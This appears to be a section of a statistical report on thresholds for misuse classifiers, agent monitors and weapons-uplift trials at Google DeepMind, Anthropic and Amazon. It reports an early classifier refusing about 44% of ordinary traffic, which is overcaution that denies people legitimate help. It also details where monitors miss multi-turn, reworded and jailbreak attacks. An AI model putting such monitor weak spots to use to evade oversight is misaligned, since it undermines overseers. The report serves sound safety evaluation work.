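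When each language had its own threshold for a 5% error rate, the English lead fell from 17.3–18.9 points to 6.7–13.7. For gpt-6-luna, average coverage in the other languages rose by 3.6 points, but the interval ran from −3.7 to 8.7, so the increase could be due to chance.

The requests in MASSIVE were first written in English, so translating them back might recover the original wording. About 18% of the translations matched it, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Translation narrowed the gap by nearly as much when those matches were excluded. A separate test used requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, and human translations of them into English. The interfaces handled the English versions 25.0 to 33.4 percentage points more often, so the advantage of English does not depend on English being the original.

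Translation applies the same change to every language, so a team can adopt it without fitting 51 thresholds to small samples. The team still has to check the errors afterwards. With translation, selective error in Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity Decider, because confidence increased and more wrong answers, as well as more right ones, passed the threshold.

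## Alarm thresholds for misuse classifiers

Developers of language models also use thresholds to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. When a classifier scores a request above the threshold, the system may refuse it, check it with a more expensive classifier or report it to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more misuse but flags more harmless requests. Because misuse is rare, even slightly underestimating the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, can lead to more unexpected false alarms than real ones.

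### How rare misuse affects the trade-off

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The table shows three possible thresholds for an invented classifier.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 70 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.5% |
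| High | 40 | 0.01% | 100 | 29% |

If b is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

At the low threshold, the classifier catches 90% of misuse and flags only 1% of harmless requests, but more than 99% of its alarms are false. If misuse were ten times as common, the share of real alarms at the medium threshold would rise from 6.5% to 41%. A test set in which half the cases are harmful is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in use.

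Small errors in estimating the false-alarm rate also matter. If the true rate at the medium threshold is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, reviewers get 1,000 extra false alarms. A test on 1,000 harmless cases could easily miss the difference, since it would produce about two alarms instead of one.

A classifier's default threshold may not suit the team that uses it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of which actions another model may take. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts blocked 6% of legitimate actions and missed the only attack in the test. One attack is too few to measure the detection rate. The paper recommends choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms within a stated limit.

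### A probe for cyber misuse in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed classifiers to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Most are activation probes, small models that classify a prompt using the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Because Gemini computes those numbers anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a second language model to classify the prompt.

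The researchers tested on four types of harmless input and five types of attack. The harmless inputs were short ordinary requests, short cybersecurity questions, longer cybersecurity conversations, and very long coding prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens (the words and word pieces a model divides text into). The attacks were short prompts, long prompts, conversations of several turns, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and attacks that a language model had reworded.

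The team tuned the threshold on a validation set of 8,283 short ordinary requests and 483 short attacks, with no other types of prompt. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team also deliberately made the test set differ from the validation set. For example, all the ordinary requests in the test set were about coding, while none in the validation set were. The test therefore shows how well the threshold works under distribution shift, when the data in use differs from the data used to set the threshold.

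### Weighting false alarms against misses

For each probe, the team chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on the validation data. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so the threshold minimised

(50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

The test score also included false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, with a weight of 2.

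These weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a percentage point of false alarms affects 9,999 times as many requests as a percentage point of misses, so the tenfold weight on false alarms implies that one missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio is about 100.

An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1. The researchers changed it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high, though they don't state whether they saw those rates on validation or test data. They published results for both weights, which the table compares for the probe design they selected for further experiments.

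| Test data | Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Long ordinary prompts | flagged | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Cybersecurity conversations | flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Long attacks | missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks | missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
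| Known jailbreaks | missed | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Reworded attacks | missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The choice of weights changes which classifier looks better. With a weight of 1 for misses, the probe had a lower weighted test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job (0.88% compared with 1.32%). With a weight of 5, the probe's error was higher (2.64% compared with 2.04%).

Even with the probe's 0.7% false-alarm rate on short ordinary requests, most alarms in the invented traffic above would be false. If the probe caught 91% of the 100 harmful requests, it would raise about 91 real alarms and 7,000 false ones.

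### Long prompts and other shifts

The simpler probes failed on long prompts. One averaged its score over every token in the prompt. It missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones, because a short harmful passage barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

Using the highest token score instead can cause the opposite problem, too many false alarms. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ordinary ones. Its threshold came from short prompts, and a longer prompt has more tokens that could score above it.

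The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. It worked reasonably well on long prompts even though none were used to train it or set its threshold. Training a different probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower weighted error of 2.38%, but took 22 times as much compute.

Other shifts remained difficult. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test set. It also missed more than 40% of the reworded attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 21% of them, so the weakness was not limited to probes. No classifier did best on every type of data.

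Some of the differences in the breakdown may be noise. The percentages for harmless cybersecurity conversations are consistent with a test set of 61 conversations, though Kramár and colleagues don't state the size. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be 7 false alarms, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 22%. A competing probe's 6.6% would be 4 false alarms, so a team that chose between the two probes on this result would be relying on a difference of three conversations.

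### Choosing among training seeds

A probe's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. The team trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this reduced weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, though the median reduction was only 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered more, since test error with median seeds ranged from more than 6% for simple probes to less than 3% for the best ones.

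Validation error did not reliably identify the best seed. In one design, the chosen seed had a test error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the median seed's 8.4%. In another, the chosen seed had a test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 seeds on the test data had 1.8%. Reporting the 1.8% would have been a clear case of the winner's curse, because that seed would have been selected using the test data.

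The team also tried about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. The researchers believe a large early improvement came from lucky random seeds. AlphaEvolve's designs improved less on the test data than on the validation data. Scoring each design on several seeds reduced the problem.

### How test results influenced the design

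The thresholds in the main comparison came from validation data, but the test breakdowns influenced other choices. The researchers developed the new designs in response to failures on long prompts, and they chose a probe after comparing test errors. They passed over a variant with a slightly lower error (2.50%, compared with 2.64% for the chosen probe) because its results were less certain.

The team also used test data when designing a cascade, which acts on the probe's clearest scores and sends the rest to a language model. It varied the thresholds and plotted the test results, which it considered acceptable because it varied only one parameter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was large. The AlphaEvolve search also used some long prompts that the main study reserved for testing.

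Selection on the test data probably doesn't explain the main result. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat the simple averaging probe every time. The best designs beat one another only about half the time, so the choice among them was nearly arbitrary. But the test data helped to pick the probe, so the reported errors are not an unbiased estimate of errors on new traffic. The findings informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini. The researchers don't identify the deployed probe or its threshold, so the effect of the test breakdowns on the final product is unknown.

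### Alarms for agents

A language model agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, and a monitor can raise a false alarm at any of them. The false-alarm rate per step therefore understates how often the monitor interrupts harmless tasks. If each step of a ten-step task had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one. For this reason, Gao (2026) counts alarms per task in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

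Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, which measures whether agents follow hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. One probe scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. A probe can rank cases well overall and still miss unsafe attempts at a strict threshold, which flags only the highest scores.

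Two other monitors had thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, but their rates in the test were 18.7% and 20.0%. Each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so these rates apply to a system that retries rather than to a single run.

### Refusal rates for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving out dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content, and a language model generated training examples from it. One classifier checks requests, and another checks answers as the model writes them.

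An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai because the team gave priority to blocking attacks. For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms:

- a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations;
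- a rate of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat requests;
- a rise of at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of requests that tests whether models refuse too much.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web summary of the work, reports that the rise was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that the true rise is negligible. If the model alone refused 1% of conversations, a rate of 1.38% in a second sample of 5,000 would not be significantly higher, yet a true rise of that size would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

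Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry, which the overall figure doesn't show. The figure also depends on the constitution. A version that used the same methods but a constitution covering all four types of weapon had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges an answer together with the request that led to it. Of the four systems the paper compares, the first two had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The third was a two-stage cascade whose second stage was set to flag 0.1% when used alone. In real traffic, these three systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of requests. The shift from WildChat to Claude's users lowered the refusal rate here, but a shift to other traffic could raise it.

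The fourth system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first version. Their own implementation of the earlier approach is a closer comparison because it covered the same four types of weapon. It flagged 0.073%, which makes the improvement much smaller. The two intermediate systems also had lower refusal rates than the fourth. The fourth system's advantages were that it used much less compute and resisted attacks better.

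The paper doesn't report how many conversations the 0.05% figure covers or how the team set the final threshold. A sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three flagged conversations on average, far too few to estimate the rate. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth of its value takes about 100 flagged conversations, or 200,000 in total. Some flagged conversations may also be real misuse. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, correct alarms could make up at most a fifth of the 0.05%.

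### How many harmless cases a low rate takes

By the zero-error formula, a classifier must raise no alarms on 2,995 harmless cases to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 traffic categories, each category needs 5,989 cases (ln(0.0025) / ln(0.999) = 5,988.5, rounded up), for a total of 119,780. Collecting enough cases from a category that makes up 1 in 5,000 requests takes about 30 million requests.

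A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms in 2,995 cases. A test with about 19,440 cases can allow up to 12 alarms at the same confidence, and this classifier would pass it about 82% of the time.

The same arithmetic can set the threshold directly. A team scores 2,995 independent harmless cases and raises an alarm only above the highest of those scores. This threshold raises false alarms on more than 0.1% of new harmless cases only if all 2,995 scores fell below the top 0.1% of harmless scores, which has a probability of at most 0.999^2,995, or about 5%. Gao uses a general form of this rule, which can also pick the second-highest score or a lower one when there are more cases. The rule could not set a threshold on one benchmark because it had only 23 independent harmless cases, and even a 10% limit on false alarms requires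 29 cases.

When fewer cases are used to set a threshold, the false-alarm rate in use can be far from its target even without distribution shift. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) set thresholds for detecting hidden marks in AI output, targeting a 5% false-alarm rate. Across 20 random splits into 200 and 800 cases, the measured rate ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if all the cases were unmarked and the 200 were used to set the threshold.

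Misses are harder to measure in real traffic because harmful requests are rare. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a sample of 5,000 has only about a 39% chance of containing any. Developers therefore measure misses on attacks they have written or collected, and the miss rate can depend heavily on which attacks they use. In the Gemini results, the same probe missed 2.4% of one type of attack and 42.5% of another.

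### Checking a threshold over time

Later-window validation tests a threshold on traffic from after the period used to choose it. A random split of past traffic can't show whether the threshold will keep working, because both halves come from the same period. For example, a team could choose a threshold on traffic from January to March, fix it, and count false alarms in April. If the team changes the threshold because of the April results, it needs May traffic for the next check.

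A team can also use shadow deployment, which means running the classifier on live traffic and recording its alarms without acting on them. Anthropic obtained the 0.05% figure this way. Shadow deployment measures how often the classifier would interrupt current users, but reviewers still have to read flagged requests to find out which alarms are false. It also can't show how people will respond to refusals. Once the classifier starts refusing requests, ordinary users may rephrase theirs and attackers may look for ways to avoid detection.

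After release, the team needs to detect changes in the alarm rate without reacting to every fluctuation. If it tests for an increase every week at the 0.05 level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false warning in a year of unchanged traffic, assuming weeks are independent. Sequential monitoring methods account for this repeated testing.

Suppose that the normal alarm rate is 0.05% and the team wants to detect a rise to 0.1%. It keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each flagged request doubles the total, and each other request multiplies it by 0.999/0.9995, which makes it slightly smaller. If the true rate is still 0.05%, the expected multiplier is

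0.0005 × 2 + 0.9995 × (0.999/0.9995) = 1.

The total therefore does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. The team can check the total after every request and investigate if it reaches 20. If the rate is 0.1% from the start, the total takes between about 15,500 and 19,100 requests on average to reach 20.

During a long period of normal traffic, the total falls far below 1 and becomes slow to respond to a later rise. The team can restart it every month and investigate when it reaches 240 instead of 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year at or below 5%. Monitoring 20 categories separately would raise the threshold to 4,800.

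A rise in alarms may reflect more attacks rather than more false alarms, so reviewers should read a sample of flagged requests before anyone changes the threshold. The alarm rate also doesn't directly measure missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues recommend that people regularly try to break the classifier, because a team that relies only on automated tests can overfit to them.

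## Capability thresholds in trials of weapons uplift

Misuse classifiers judge one request at a time, but developers also use thresholds to decide whether a model as a whole could help people build weapons and therefore needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The ASL-4 threshold concerns whether a model could help state weapons programmes that have moderate resources.

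Definitions like these contain no numbers, so a developer has to choose tests and decide which scores matter. Quizzes are a weak guide because a model may answer better than experts do and still be of little use to a beginner, who may not know what to ask or which answers are wrong. The beginner might also have found the same information online. Developers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model than with public tools alone. In a human trial, some participants get the model and others get only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the internet is used for comparison because it is the most accessible alternative.

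Trials of weapons uplift are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The trials are also small, and each can produce many results to choose from.

### Amazon's trial in four weapon domains

In one of the largest trials, researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model on all four types of weapon (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Participants had little relevant training. In most domains, they had to have taken at least one college course in the subject but not completed a degree in it. They wrote attack plans for a fixed scenario, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

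Each participant worked in one domain and belonged to one of three groups:

- Group A, the crossover group, wrote a plan on the first day without the model and revised it on the second day with the model.
- Group B, the control group, wrote a plan on the first day without the model.
- Group C, the treatment group, wrote a plan on the first day with the model.

| Domain | Group A | Group B | Group C |
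|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 |

These figures add up to 531, slightly more than the total of 527 that Gupta and colleagues give elsewhere.

The researchers used the three groups to estimate two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, which they estimated by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is the model's help in improving an existing plan, which they estimated by comparing Group A's first-day and second-day plans. Because nobody revised a plan without the model, some of the improvement on the second day could come from the extra four hours of work.

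Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Technical experts rated each step for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Experts in security and terrorism rated each step for the chance of success and the chance that the authorities would intervene. Both panels also judged each plan as a whole.

The researchers declared "material uplift" in a domain if at least one metric met two conditions, and met them for both kinds of uplift:

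1. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
2. The increase was at least 10% of the metric's range, which is one point on an 11-point scale.

The number of metrics matters because any one of them can trigger the finding. Gupta and colleagues don't state how many comparisons they corrected for. Their lists of metrics and steps imply 29 metrics each in the chemical and biological domains, 24 in the radiological and 22 in the nuclear, or about 208 comparisons across two kinds of uplift. If the correction covered one kind of uplift in one domain with 29 metrics, a p-value had to be at most 0.0017. If it covered the whole study, the limit was 0.00024.

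### Why only one domain was confirmed

Even a much simpler study would need some protection against false findings. Suppose that it used one metric in each domain and tested both kinds of uplift, which makes eight tests. If the model had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one positive result at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95^8 = 34%.

A Bonferroni correction would reduce this familywise error rate to just under 5%. Without a correction, the rate would be 77% for 29 independent metrics in a single domain. The real figure would be lower because metrics that describe the same plans tend to rise and fall together.

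Requiring both kinds of uplift also reduces false alarms. If the model had no effect, a metric would pass two independent tests at the 5% level only 0.25% of the time. The rate would be higher here because the two comparisons share data. If Group A's first-day plans happened to be poor, both estimates of uplift would rise. If the model helped people write new plans but not revise them, a false finding would depend on the revision test alone, and its probability would be 5%.

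The requirement also makes real dangers harder to detect. Two independent tests that each detect an effect 80% of the time will both detect it only 64% of the time. A model that helped people only when they started from scratch would not count as providing material uplift.

Gupta and colleagues also used secondary criteria, each with its own threshold. The table shows three of them, with the thresholds in brackets.

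| Result | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated as expert-level instruction | 69% (10%) | 19% (10%) | 68% (10%) | 26% (10%) |
| Contained technical instruction | 97.8% (70%) | 96% (70%) | 96% (70%) | 97% (70%) |
| Estimated chance that the plan succeeds in delivery | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
| Material uplift | no | no | yes | no |

All four domains exceeded the first two thresholds. These results are only screening signals, because they describe what people produced with the model, without a comparison group. Only the radiological domain met the test for material uplift, which is the only one of the three that accounts for what people could do without the model. In the chemical domain, one kind of revisionist uplift came close to meeting it.

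The third row shows how separate thresholds can create differences between subgroups. The researchers based each threshold on the success rate of past plots. The radiological threshold of 7% comes from 3 successes in 42 plots (exact 95% confidence interval about 1.5% to 19.5%). The model's 23% is above that whole interval, so the small sample probably didn't change the result. But 23% would have been below the biological threshold of 26%, and the chemical domain's 11% would have been above the radiological threshold.

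The radiological result was "confirmed" only in the sense that it passed a stricter test in the same trial; no second group of participants had repeated it. In their written summary of that result, Gupta and colleagues mention only generative uplift, although their rule requires both kinds.

Amazon then trained the model to resist the misuse that the trial had identified, and updated its content filters. In a follow-up test, the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The researchers don't report how many people took part. Part of any improvement may be due to chance, as with the Korean error rate in the first example. Testing the original and changed models side by side on new participants would separate the effect of the changes from chance.

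### A laboratory trial with few successes

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skills directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

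The researchers prespecified one primary outcome, the completion of three core tasks. In the model group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.759).

With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Given the low rate in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

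After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a partial-pooling model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

The breakdowns showed more signs of uplift. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the p-value was 0.025. But a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary tasks would require a p-value below 0.0125, even without accounting for the choice between analyzing all participants and only regular attenders. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because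 people who fail an early step can't complete the later ones.

Hong and colleagues also examined whether some kinds of people benefited more. Nonverbal reasoning skills had almost the same estimated relationship with success in cell culture in the internet and model groups, with odds ratios of 1.95 and 1.84 (p = 0.90 for the interaction). The relationship was statistically significant in the internet group (p = 0.020) but not in the model group (p = 0.075). That difference in significance does not show that language models make up for weaker reasoning.

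The team changed the success threshold for one task after the laboratory work had ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used a language model. This order matters more than the date of the change, because it means the researchers could not have picked the threshold to favour one group.

The trial tested mid-2025 models with beginners who had four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating its results as a worst-case estimate.

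### What groups of ten can detect

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 was much smaller. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Experts from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is approximately

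(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

standard deviations. For n = 10 this gives 1.25, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 1.3. An earlier laboratory pilot by Anthropic, which found no uplift in 2024, had eight people in total. If they were split evenly, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than two standard deviations. By comparison, Amazon's chemical trial, with 45 people in one group and 92 in the other, could detect about 0.5 standard deviations in a single test, or about 0.7 after correction for 29 tests.

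Claude Opus 4 had a large enough effect to show up even in a small trial. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. It reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Both results were below the lower threshold, but Opus 4's was close enough that Anthropic was "unable to rule out ASL-3", so the company released it with ASL-3 safeguards. It released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

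Anthropic reported the three averages with margins of ±13, ±11 and ±13 points but didn't explain what the margins represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had 10 people, the one-sided 95% upper bound on uplift is about 3.4 times for Opus 4 and 2.3 times for Sonnet 4. Only Sonnet 4's bound is below 2.8 times, which supports both decisions. If the margins are standard errors, the trial can't rule out uplift of 2.8 times or more for either model.

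A larger trial might have settled the question for Opus 4, but it would have needed about 190 people in each group. If the true uplift were 2.53 times, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the uplift was below 2.8 times.

Anthropic also used evidence from outside this trial. On one automated virology test, Opus 4 scored 0.83 in the best of five attempts, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had set as evidence for ASL-3. Anthropic also tested several versions of each model from different stages of training and gave its decision-makers the highest score from any version. Picking the highest score inflates the result (the winner's curse), but here that errs on the side of caution, because it makes a dangerous model less likely to pass as safe.

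### Thresholds in later system cards

Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A rule-out test has a low threshold, and a score below it is evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A rule-in test has a higher threshold and is used to find evidence that the model has the capability. A model that exceeds a rule-out threshold may still be safe, but the test can no longer show that it is.

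Claude Opus 4.5 came close to several rule-out thresholds. In a trial where experts with PhDs wrote virology protocols, Anthropic had specified two possible warning signs in advance: an average score more than 2 times that of the internet group, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. The results were 1.97 times and 5.8 failures, so neither sign appeared. But the trial had few participants, so the true uplift could easily have been above 2 times.

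On a separate set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not do the job of a junior researcher. Its reasons were that the tests covered short tasks rather than the whole job, and that none of the 18 staff it surveyed thought the model had reached that level.

By February 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, Anthropic had changed one of its virology thresholds. Previously, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures counted as a warning. The new threshold was 1.8, which a model is less likely to reach. Anthropic explained that, after further analysis and expert advice, it considered 1.8 more representative of the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

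The change didn't affect the result for Opus 4.6, since an average of 6.6 failures triggers neither the old threshold nor the new one. But the average had fallen from 9.57 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 8.36 with Opus 4 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5, so a later model might soon have reached the old threshold. Anthropic didn't report whether it made the change before it saw the Opus 4.6 results.

These trials are also hard to compare because participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, and because the reported results for Opus 4.5 changed without explanation. They were a score of 0.668 and 5.8 failures in its own system card, but 0.61 and 5.6 in the next one.

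In another trial, Anthropic gave 20 biologists with PhDs a creative research task and split them into a model group and an internet group. It decided in advance that a warning would require both a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. People with the model scored about twice as high, but experts judged no plan both highly creative and likely to work. Requiring full successes makes the rule less sensitive to the exact average, though it then depends on the judgement of a few graders. The trial of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, seems to have ended similarly. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, no participant wrote a plan that graders considered both credible and highly dependent on the model's help.

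As models improved, they exceeded more of the automated thresholds. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that its automated biology tests for ASL-4 could no longer rule out much and that it relied mainly on human trials and expert testing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 based its main conclusion on two thresholds defined in words. CB-1 covers meaningful help for someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 covers the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

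### Criticism and the developers' reasons

Some critics object that developers leave their thresholds undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized a policy whose wording matches Amazon's for promising action at "material uplift" without defining the term, and called for numerical thresholds. Gupta and colleagues later set one, an increase of 10% of a metric's range, and they expect to revise their threshold values as models improve.

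In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might fail for a later, more capable model.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, likewise accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence behind it. The reviewers estimated that fewer than ten experts may have done the human testing, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. They also objected that no outside organisation had checked the conclusion on chemical and biological risks, although outsiders had reviewed other risks. They calculated that the human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which could make the model look less capable than it is.

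Anthropic's system cards contain partial answers to such objections. The company keeps some thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with external testing partners. It called its virology thresholds for Opus 4.5 deliberately cautious, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless, and said it might revise them. It also treats the threshold on any one test as a reference point, and senior staff make the final decision after considering all the evidence.

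These are reasonable grounds for not basing a decision on one noisy score, but they don't remove the risk of choosing evidence after seeing it. If a developer sets aside every test on which a model exceeds the threshold, the remaining tests will tend to be the ones that make the model look safe. A written rule for when to drop a test or change a threshold, adopted before the next results arrive, would reduce that risk.

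### Whether to correct when a missed danger is worse

In these trials, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, which raises the question of whether to correct for multiple comparisons at all. The choice can change the reported conclusion. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 OpenAI trial of 50 experts and 50 students that found at most mild uplift, and none that was significant after correction.

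The argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is that it reduces false alarms. Each false alarm can delay a release or lead to safeguards that block legitimate biologists, and staff who see many may start to ignore real warnings.

The argument against correcting for multiple tests is that it makes each test less sensitive. Suppose a one-sided test detects a real danger 80% of the time at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, it detects the same danger only about 50% of the time. A developer could also make a warning less likely by adding irrelevant metrics, because each one makes the significance threshold stricter for all the others.

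The costs can settle the matter for a given test. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous in the domain, M the cost of missing the danger and F the cost of a false alarm. The correction raises the probability of a miss by 0.30 × q and lowers the probability of a false alarm by 0.044 × (1 − q). It is therefore worthwhile only if

M / F < 0.14 × (1 − q) / q.

If q is 10%, the correction is worthwhile only when a miss is less than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. If q is 1%, that ratio rises to about 14. Since a miss could contribute to mass casualties, the correction is hard to defend on these grounds unless the danger is very unlikely. The same reasoning may justify a limit looser than 5%, since 5% has no special status in the formula.

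A second trial can partly offset the drawbacks of either choice. The developer treats every uncorrected positive result as a provisional warning, adds safeguards, and repeats only the flagged tests with new participants. If the model is harmless and the eight tests are independent, the chance that at least one is positive in both trials is about 2%. A real danger with an 80% chance of detection in each trial would be detected in both 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the single corrected test. The second trial's estimate of uplift is also not inflated by the winner's curse. However, recruiting more people takes time and money.

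### Declaring every domain safe

Whether a correction is needed also depends on how the rule combines the domains. If a rule raises a warning when any domain exceeds the threshold, each extra domain adds another chance of a false alarm. Extra domains instead make it harder to pass a rule that declares the model safe only if the upper bound on uplift is below the threshold in every domain.

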